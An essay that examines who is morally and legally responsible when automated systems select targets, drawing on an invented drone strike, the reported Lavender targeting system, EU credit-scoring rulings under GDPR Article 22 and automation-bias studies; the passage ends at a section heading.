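# Moral and legal responsibility when automated systems select targets and act

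## What the question is and what "responsibility" can mean

Some machines pick out a person or an object and act against it. A weapon can find a vehicle and fire on it. A welfare agency's computer can calculate a debt and send the demand, and a company's software can dismiss a worker whose performance figures fall below a set level. People built these systems, bought them and switched them on, but no person chose that particular vehicle, debtor or worker. When the choice is wrong, philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about who deserves the blame, who must explain the harm and who must pay for it. Part of the disagreement is about machines, but a good deal of it is about the word "responsible", which people use to mean several different things, often in the same sentence.

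An invented case helps to keep them apart. An army kills a delivery driver because it took him for a weapons courier. He was carrying flour, and a phone call to the mill would have shown it. The death could come about in any of these ways:

1. An analyst watches video of the road for a week, decides that this man is the courier and orders the strike.
2. A program scores every driver in the district by routes and phone contacts and puts this man at the top of a list. The analyst approves the name, and the strike goes ahead.
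3. An officer launches an armed drone with instructions to destroy vehicles that move in a certain pattern. The drone finds the van, matches it and fires. Nobody in the army knows that the driver exists until he is dead.

It makes no difference to the driver whether an analyst or an automated system selected him. The one difference for his family may be whether anyone can tell them why he was selected. An analyst can give reasons, even bad ones. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people affected by automated decisions often cannot find out how the system reached its output, and that when the system uses machine learning, even an expert may not know which pattern it found.

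The operator's position changes a great deal from case to case. The analyst who picked the driver had a false belief about him. The analyst who approved the name had a belief about a list. The officer had no belief about the driver, only about a kind of vehicle and how well the drone recognises it. The designer's connection to the death grows as the operator's weakens. Whoever built the camera that recorded the week of video had little to do with the death, but whoever wrote the drone's matching pattern did more than most to determine which van was destroyed. The army's position hardly changes, because in each case it wanted couriers killed and decided how much checking was justified to avoid killing a stranger.

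### Six tests

At least six different relations to this death go by the name of responsibility, and each has its own test.

1. Causal responsibility: would the driver have lived if this person had acted differently?
2. Blameworthiness: did this person do wrong, with control over the act and knowledge of what they were doing?
3. Answerability: does this person owe the family an explanation and a justification, whether or not they are to blame?
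4. Criminal liability: did this person do what the criminal law forbids, in the state of mind that the crime requires?
5. Civil liability: does the law oblige this person or company to compensate the family?
6. The responsibility of a state or organisation: does the conduct count as the army's own, and did it breach a duty?

Causation is the easiest test of responsibility to pass and the least informative. The analyst caused the death by picking the driver, or by approving his name, and the officer caused it by launching the drone. Automation mostly adds causes, such as the programmers and the suppliers of the phone data. The drone is also a cause, which suggests that causing a harm is not enough for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the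 explosion but may not be to blame for it. The three deaths differ most in blame, because the analyst and the officer knew such different things in each case.

Answerability need not vary. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that whoever sets the rules under which an AI agent will work must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Their example is a program that handles a research leader's correspondence, not a weapon, and their argument is philosophical and does not bind courts. Still, the reasoning seems to carry over to the drone. The officer had a chance to take precautions before the launch, so she owes the family an account even if she did everything properly. Automation can leave her without the means to give one, because if she does not know why the drone matched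 this van, she can tell the family little more than that it did.

Criminal liability is more fragile. It depends on somebody's state of mind, and the officer had no thought of this driver, so a charge that she meant to kill a civilian would probably fail. A charge built on risks that she knowingly took might not. (An analyst who honestly mistook the driver for a fighter may have a defence as well, and that has nothing to do with machines.)

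Civil liability is often easier to establish. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) compares two models of responsibility. The culpability model requires a free and voluntary choice and actual knowledge of the facts, while the negligence model requires only that someone caused the damage and should have foreseen and avoided it. The designer of the matching pattern did not actually know about the driver, but could perhaps have foreseen that a loose pattern would kill the wrong people. Some rules impose liability without any fault. Armies are often immune from such suits, so a company whose machine does the same harm on a public road is a clearer example.

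The army's own responsibility is the same in every case, even though the officer can be less blameworthy, and harder to convict, than the analyst who chose the driver himself. Armed forces are an arm of the state, so the killing is the state's conduct whether an analyst, a list or a drone singled out the van. The killing may still not be a breach if the rule excuses honest mistakes, but the state would have had the same excuse if a person had made the mistake.

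### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually make blame depend on two conditions, control over the act and knowledge of what one was doing. Both go back at least to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle wrote that people earn praise and blame only for what is voluntary, and that compulsion and ignorance make an act involuntary. Compulsion in the full sense means that the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries someone off. When a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm, Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary than not, because the captain does it himself, even though he hates doing it.

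Nobody in the driver's story is like the person in the whirlwind. An analyst who had to approve the name or lose his post is like the captain. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) interprets most officials' claims that they had no choice in the same way. On his reading, the officials did not choose the range of options, and what they deserve depends on which options they really had. The officer is a harder case because she had complete control over the launch but none over the selection of the van, and people disagree about how much influence over a machine is enough to make someone responsible.

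As for knowledge, Aristotle excuses only ignorance of particulars, such as what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument and for what purpose. He calls ignorance of right and wrong vice and does not excuse it. One of his examples of excusable ignorance is a man who fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it works. Aristotle thought the most important particulars were the person affected and the result, and the officer knew neither when she launched the drone.

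*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) divides the knowledge condition into parts, which makes that excuse look weaker. Suppose John presses a button on a wall, starting a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. For John to be directly to blame, it seems that he must have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow and what else he could have done. If he thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and so could not know what made it wrong or what might follow.

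The officer has a weaker excuse than John. She knew that she was launching an armed drone, what armed drones do, and that she could leave it on the ground. The remaining question is whether she foresaw the consequences. Philosophers disagree about how specific that foresight must be. Some require a belief that this particular kind of harm, such as a broken arm, could result, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. Neither view requires her to know who the victim would be. If she knew that the drone sometimes kills people who are not couriers, she had enough foresight on either view, even if she had never heard of this victim. Her ignorance helps her only if she did not know that the drone makes such mistakes.

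Sometimes a person does not know because she never asked. Aristotle observed that lawmakers punish ignorance when the offender is responsible for it. They doubled the penalty for offences committed when drunk, and they punished negligent people who could have taken the trouble to find out. The modern philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission by which people cause their own later ignorance. For example, John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. The officer might have skipped the briefing on the drone's test results, and the analyst might have stopped opening the file behind each name.

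Philosophers disagree about when such a failure deserves blame. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that they are culpable whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The argument for volitionism is hard to refute. If John is to blame for the treadmill only because he is to blame for not reading the booklet, then he must either have known that skipping it was wrong or be to blame for not knowing that. The same condition applies at each earlier step, so he is to blame only if the chain leads back to something he did in full awareness that he should not. This is rarely the case, so most ordinary blame for ignorant wrongdoing would be a mistake. Most philosophers take this conclusion as a sign that the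 argument has gone wrong somewhere.

William FitzPatrick would blame people whose ignorance comes from laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, if one could reasonably have expected better of them. Neil Levy replies that people who do not see these habits as vices have no reason, from their own point of view, to correct them. Alexander Guerrero thinks that going ahead despite being unsure can be enough for blame. Volitionism excuses an officer who sincerely trusts the drone because she never looked into it, but FitzPatrick probably does not.

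The volitionist result seems hard to accept for armies and agencies, because it would reward any organisation that keeps bad test results from the people who sign the orders. Thompson instead holds officials responsible even if they did not foresee the particular mistake, provided they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. On that standard, an officer is not excused by never having asked how often the drone is wrong.

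### The machine as an object

The drone itself could be to blame only if it had the capacities that moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers generally think non-human animals and very young children lack these capacities, and there is little reason to think a program that matches vans to a pattern has them.

The law reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold neither. This distinction has roots in ancient Rome. Wherever the law has ruled on the matter, AI systems are objects. When an object does harm, courts trace the harm to a subject, such as the owner or manufacturer, or attribute it to an act of God. If a dog bites someone, for example,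 the owner, who should have known that dogs bite, can owe damages, but the dog cannot. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American case about automated driving, the car was likewise an object, and responsibility depended on what the driver, the company and others in the supply chain had done.

A company is a legal person, but it is a device for arranging rights and duties among human beings, who make its decisions. A legal person set up around a drone would work the same way, and people would still have to act and pay for it. Alexander and colleagues think that making today's systems legal subjects would strain the law more than leaving them as objects, though they tentatively favour recognising some far more humanlike future systems as persons in their own right. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) already recommends developing ways to hold an AI itself, or an entity associated with it,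 accountable, because some systems may have no owner whom anyone can find. That is a real difficulty for software loose on the internet, but not much of one for an army's drone, which has an owner and has nothing of its own that a court could seize.

### Many hands

That leaves the people around the machine, and there may be many of them. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. He was writing about the modern state, and the problem does not depend on computers. It arises in the driver's death even when the analyst chooses the target, because other people filmed the road, wrote the rules on who may be struck and flew the aircraft. Software adds programmers, testers, buyers and the people who supplied the data.

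Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, so he asked what each individual caused and could have done instead. Many excuses fail this test. One is an analyst's plea that if he had refused the name, the next shift would have approved it. Every analyst could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for a killing that several people were ready to carry out. To avoid this, in his later paper Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been ready to replace it.

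Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may be out of all proportion to anything that any of them did. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci*, a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, raises the same problem about driverless cars, where it is difficult to ensure that blaming everyone a little adds up to the right amount. People who act alongside many others also tend to play down the moral weight of their own part, an effect that *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* connects with bureaucracy. Thompson would deal with this mismatch in advance by naming particular people to oversee how the organisation works, giving them the independence and knowledge to do so, and making it their job to correct its faults or press for correction. If they neglected that job, everyone would know whom to blame. He admits the irony of involving more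 people to solve a problem that arises because so many are involved.

### Four possible answers

Automation could remove responsibility, move it, hide it or leave it where it was, and its effect on blame may differ from its effect on compensation.

If automation removes responsibility, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible, although it seems right to hold someone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If automation leaves responsibility where it was, the drone is one more piece of equipment, and whoever would have been responsible for a badly aimed gun is responsible for the drone.

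Several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who shoot the mayor. Either bullet would have killed her, and each assassin is fully responsible. Saying that automation moves responsibility, for instance from the analyst to the designer, can obscure this. People tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that finding one culprit lets the others off. Some proposals for AI also treat it as fixed. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives every party a weight between zero and one and assigns the remainder to institutions. That makes sense for compensation, where a sum of money has to be divided, but it fits blame badly, because an officer who ignored the test results is no less to blame when the designer was also careless.

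Automation may also hide responsibility. Somebody meets the conditions for it, but the records are missing, the system is opaque, or people blame whoever was closest to the event. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat. Hidden and absent responsibility look the same to the driver's family, who hear in either case that nobody was at fault. Only an inquiry with access to the files can distinguish them, by finding out whether the officer knew about the drone's errors or had received a warning she did not read.

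## Scores, decisions and actions: where the choice of a target is made

Such an inquiry would find that people had made several decisions affecting the driver before his name came up, most of them without knowing that he existed. The version of his death with the ranked list is the easiest to analyse because it contains every step. It is a case of automated scoring, in which a system ranks people and someone else acts on the result. The drone version is a case of automatic action, in which nobody chooses the particular target, but much the same steps come before the shot.

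### From category to strike

Somebody first has to define the category. "Weapons courier" might mean a man who moves rifles every week, or anyone who once drove a crate across town for a cousin. Commanders and their lawyers would normally choose the definition, and later steps cannot correct a bad one. If it includes people the army has no right to attack, a program that applies it perfectly will still list the wrong people.

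Engineers and intelligence staff then choose the data. No file records who carries weapons, so in this case they use routes and phone contacts as proxies. A man who delivers flour to half the district drives to many of the same places as a courier and calls many of the same people. The staff also choose the examples the program learns from. If they label couriers' friends as couriers, the program will learn to select couriers' friends.

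The program computes the score using a method its designers chose, but nobody makes a choice about this driver at this step. A score of 87 out of 100 would mean only that his records resemble the examples more closely than most drivers' records do, and the army would not have to act on it.

The driver is on the target list because a commander decided that everyone with a score above 80 goes on it. That threshold may be a single number in a settings file, and if the commander had set it to 90, the driver would have stayed off the list.

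Review is the first step at which anyone may consider this man rather than drivers in general. The analyst can open the file, call the mill and remove the name if the army gives him the time, information and authority. After review, somebody orders the strike, chooses the time and place, and releases the weapon.

If the army abolishes the review and connects the list to its drones, a system that only scored automatically now also acts automatically, without any change to the scoring program. An expert who examined only the program's code could not tell whether its scores were reviewed first or led directly to action.

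Everyone who acted before the analyst chose a rule under which some people would be hit, but only the analyst, or whoever gave the order, chose the driver. The commander who set the threshold has never heard of the driver but may know roughly how many names on the list are wrong, and so can be to blame for accepting too many mistakes. The analyst may have no idea how many other names are wrong but could have found out about the flour, and so can be to blame for the mistake about the driver.

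Someone who chooses a targeting rule may be more to blame for its mistakes than a legislature is for wrongful convictions. Every rule hits some people it should not, and criminal courts convict some innocent people under any standard of proof short of certainty. Few of us blame the legislature for each of those convictions, but a court hears the defendant before it applies the standard. When nobody reviews the list, the driver is targeted on the threshold alone, without a hearing.

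Choosing a rule can also amount to choosing a person. If the commander orders strikes on white vans that leave the mill before six in the morning, and he knows that only one van does, he has chosen its driver as a target.

### What the threshold fixes

Suppose a program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true targets. With a loose threshold, it catches 90% of the true targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With a strict threshold, it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

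| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True targets flagged | 900 | 600 |
| True targets missed | 100 | 400 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged people who are true targets | about 8% | about 38% |
| Time to review every file at 20 seconds each | about 60 hours | about 9 hours |
| Time to review every file at 30 minutes each | about 5,400 hours | about 800 hours |

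More than nine in ten of the people on the loose list do not belong there, even with an error rate of only 1%, because true targets are rare. If N is the population, T the number of true targets, s the share of them that the threshold catches and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are true targets is sT / (sT + f(N − T)). Since 999,000 people are not true targets, even a small f produces many mistakes. If 100,000 of the million had been true targets, about 91% of the people flagged at the same loose threshold would have been true targets. A buyer can therefore learn little from a good test result in one population about how the program will do in another.

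It also matters which figure the buyer hears. The loose threshold classifies 98.99% of the million correctly, because it leaves almost all of the people who are not targets alone, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a system that is 99% accurate. (A program that flagged nobody at all would score 99.9%.)

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 300 more true targets and wrongly flags 8,991 more people, or about 30 for each extra target. Whoever sets the threshold accepts that trade-off, whether or not anyone has explained it to them, and decides how many people the system will wrongly hit without knowing who they are. In practice they have only estimates, because nobody has a list of the true targets to check against, and the estimates are only as good as the testing behind them. A commander who has seen these figures has still foreseen enough to be blamed, because blame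 does not depend on being able to name the victims.

The threshold also limits how much review is possible. One analyst working 40 hours a week would need more than two and a half years to spend half an hour on each of the 10,890 files on the loose list, but only about a week and a half to spend 20 seconds on each. A commander who sets a loose threshold, employs three analysts and wants the list by the end of the month has decided how long they will look at each name, even if his orders call for careful checking. An analyst who did check carefully would have to reject about 92% of the files.

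### Lavender

The best-known real list of this kind is one the Israeli army reportedly drew up in Gaza with a system called Lavender. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *‘Lavender’* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to his account, which Fortune (2024) relayed without verifying, the army trained Lavender on data about known militants, the system then rated other people from 1 to 100, and a high rating made someone a potential target.

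According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, and the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers did not have to check why it had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One of them described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and said that a check usually took about 20 seconds, enough to make sure that the target was a man. The article alleged that officers worked this way although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

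Several of the allegations concern the earlier steps. One source complained that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the training examples. Another said that the number of people marked kept changing as the army moved its threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defence staff. A separate tool was reportedly used to choose when to strike. The Conversation describes the claim that this system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families.

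The alleged 10% is the share of marked people who should not have been on Lavender's list, which is a different quantity from the 1% in the worked example. The army reportedly arrived at this figure by checking a sample of several hundred marked names. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were mistakes. Lavender's list would still be far more accurate than either of the invented lists. But the check used the army's own definition of a militant, so if that definition was too wide, a civil defence worker who fitted it was counted as correctly marked.

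Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A check that the target is male removes the women from the list but leaves every man whom the system confused with somebody else. If the officers described it accurately, this was nominal review, meaning approval by people who lack the time, information or authority to refuse. +972 Magazine also drew attention to *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 published under a pen name. He proposed a machine that could generate thousands of targets and avoid the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. The book does not prove how anybody used Lavender two years later, but it makes quick approval harder to regard as an accident.

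The Israeli army rejected the account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any artificial intelligence system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom it may attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives. A few days later, the army's spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

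Both sides agree that a system of that name existed and that the army used it when gathering intelligence on people it took for militants, but little else is settled. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank about nine months into the war, judged that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully assess the claims unless the army gave them access to its systems. No independent inquiry with that access appears to have reported since, so the only sources for the 10% and the 20 seconds are still unnamed officers, and only the army's own statements support its claim that every target is independently examined.

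### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, defended itself in much the same way as the Israeli army, and in its case a court ruled on the defence. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the result to banks and other businesses. The case *OQ v Land Hessen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023 and lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, began when a lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it delete some that she thought wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

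The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU interprets the article as a general prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

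OQ had complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22 when a third party draws strongly on it. The CJEU checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble mentions measures as well as decisions in the narrow sense and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
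2. It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scores did.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases, and for the CJEU that was enough.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of how it had arrived at the score, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally do not have that information. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when it plays a determining role in whether a person gets credit. The agency may then calculate the score only if one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German statute met that condition, since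 it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

Whether SCHUFA makes a decision therefore depends, awkwardly, on what the lender does with the score. The same score seems to count as a decision if a bank follows it, but only as information if the bank weighs it against payslips. Verfassungsblog (2023) considers the existence of a decision the least obvious of the three conditions and notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave on this point. An agency with evidence that its customers often depart from its scores would have a better case than SCHUFA had for saying that it does not make the decision.

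A later CJEU case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), dealt with what the person is entitled to be told. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and this information suggested, if anything, that her credit was good. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this did not explain her score. She was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

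A court-appointed expert in Vienna wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores to check hers against. The CJEU held that she had a genuine right to an explanation, but that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The company cannot refuse because the system is complex, and trade secrets are not a complete excuse. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that claims secrecy must give the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

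Such an explanation would mean a good deal to the driver's family. They might learn that two phone calls put him above 80 and that he would have scored 74 without them. But the GDPR does not apply to the Israeli army or to the national security activities of EU states.

### Revisions in Britain and the EU

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D drop the general prohibition, so an organisation can now leave significant decisions to a machine on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. It must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

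The Act also defines "solely". The word had long been a concern, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers. A single human click might have been enough to take a decision outside the article. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision came from profiling. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen is probably not meaningfully involved. So the Act permits more automation than the EU does, but makes it harder to pass automation off as human judgement. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

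The European Commission proposed its own revision on 19 November 2025, in a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the same decision. This second change matters because a bank can nearly always find a clerk to read a loan application, which under the existing text is a reason to doubt that automation is necessary. The campaign group Liberties opposes loosening the rules on automated decisions, citing the Dutch welfare scandal.

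The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, and the final wording depends on talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. Until the new law takes effect, the current Article 22 applies, as the CJEU has interpreted it.

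### "The system only recommends"

SCHUFA argued that its customers made the decisions, and the Israeli army argued that its analysts did. Both statements may accurately describe the software, which produced credit scores or database entries but did not itself refuse loans or drop bombs. Whether a recommendation was also the decision depends on what the people who received it did. The CJEU considered this when it relied on the finding that banks refused loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

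But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful reviewers would nearly always agree with a program that was nearly always right. The CJEU could leave this aside because Article 22 concerns how a decision affects a person, not whether the bank was negligent. To know whether the reviewers exercised judgement, one has to compare how often they refused with how often the system was wrong. On the loose list in the worked example, reviewers who approved nearly every name would be approving mostly mistakes. On Lavender's list, if the alleged error rate is right, competent analysts would have rejected about one name in ten. If they rejected one in a thousand, the system was in effect choosing the targets, whatever the directives required. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, can produce such a low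 rejection rate even among people who are trying to check.

The two cases differ in what the reviewers could check. A bank generally has no access to the calculation behind a SCHUFA score, so a loan officer who doubts the score can only compare it with the applicant's own papers. The Israeli officers reportedly could have consulted the raw intelligence but were not required to. This makes the army's claim more plausible than SCHUFA's in one respect, because its analysts had the means to decide for themselves, but it also gives them less of an excuse if they did not.

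If the army's account is entirely correct and its analysts examined each target independently, then the analysts chose each person, and Lavender was closer to a filing system than to a judge. It could still have influenced who died, because analysts examine the people a system brings to their attention. A man mistaken for a militant would have come under suspicion he would otherwise have escaped, and his life would have depended on an analyst noticing the mistake.

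Treating the score as a decision does not excuse the person who acts on it either. The CJEU made SCHUFA answerable for its scores but did not excuse the bank from answering for its refusals. The judgment also concerns answerability rather than blame. By analogy, its reasoning would support requiring the people who set Lavender's categories and thresholds to account for them. It would not show that any of them had committed a crime, or that the officers who approved the names were innocent.

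The army could test the two accounts of Lavender by counting the names that analysts rejected. If analysts examined every target, they should have rejected many names, for reasons specific to the individual. If they spent 20 seconds checking that each target was a man, they should have rejected few names, most of them women's.

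## Human approval and human control

Counting rejections would show how the analysts behaved as a group, but not whether the analyst who approved the delivery driver as a target made that decision himself. If he saw the driver's name, clicked "approve" and opened the next file, he helped to cause the strike. Whether he also decided on it depends on what he was able to do before he clicked.

To understand what he was approving, the operator needed to know that a score of 87 measures resemblance to earlier examples, that his click would lead to a missile strike rather than another round of checks, and roughly how many names on such a list are wrong. He needed to be able to doubt the score, which is hard for someone who has never seen one turn out wrong, and to have a way to check it, such as the file, a telephone and half an hour. He also needed to be able to refuse without suffering consequences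 that nobody could fairly ask him to accept.

Review may still be nominal when the analyst has most of these abilities. If he has a complete file and enough time to read it, but his superior reverses every rejection, the superior is making the decision. If he has full power to reject names but only twenty seconds for each, he can only reject them more or less at random. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that an army that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipped precautions.

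An army can give its analysts time, files and authority, but it cannot make them doubt a system's output by ordering them to. They may still approve the wrong person because the number on the screen looks convincing. Psychologists have been measuring this tendency to trust automated output too readily, called automation bias, since the 1990s.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended a step that the gauges contradicted, students took the step about 65% of the time, often without looking at the gauges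 in front of them.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the driver's case. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and then change their answer. The researchers varied how thoroughly tested the adviser was said to be, and asked participants what they knew about AI.

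People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course might make wary analysts more trusting. But changing an answer to follow the AI is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be right, and this experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how many wrong targets a real unit would approve.

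Automation bias affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists classified 20% correctly and the very experienced ones 46%.

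Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published a small randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI critically and had been taught that it makes mistakes. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those given clean advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

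The amount of work it takes to disagree also affects whether people do. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an image-labelling task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. When participants had to correct any error they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Many offices similarly make refusing more work than approving. If an approval takes one click and a rejection requires a written justification, the form favours approval, even though the analyst has complete authority to refuse.

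### From the laboratory to the operator

None of these participants was deciding whether to kill somebody. Soldiers have more training than students, and the risk of killing a civilian may make them more careful. Other differences could make them less careful. The doctors in Pakistan encountered errors in half of their cases, while an operator whose system has been right for months has little reason to expect an error. Experiments also rarely reproduce fatigue, a backlog of files, or a commander's deadline.

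In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq and killed both its crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them. According to the British inquiry, they had about one minute to decide and no data link to their headquarters, so they could hardly check the classification. They had also trained more to recognise generic threats than to spot false alarms. One accident cannot show how often this happens, and a crew without a computer might also have fired, but the case shows that operators in a real war can face the conditions that produce automation bias in a laboratory.

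I don't expect the laboratory percentages to carry over to an intelligence unit. The finding that people miss a machine's errors even when they try to check it is much more likely to apply there, because it appears among students, radiologists and doctors, and in tasks that have little in common. That finding may be enough for judging responsibility. A commander who has an analyst review a machine's ranked list can foresee that the analyst will miss errors they would have caught working alone, so the commander cannot treat the analyst's approval as proof that somebody checked the list.

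Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts blame to front-line officials when the algorithm fails. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that their proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

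Green's proposal puts the burden on the right party, but it leaves a gap when the right answers are unknown. An agency can test oversight of a benefits program on past files with known answers, but an army has no list of the true couriers to test its analysts against. It would have to plant false names and count how many the analysts approve. Airport security services already do something similar with fake weapons in luggage.

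### The moral crumple zone

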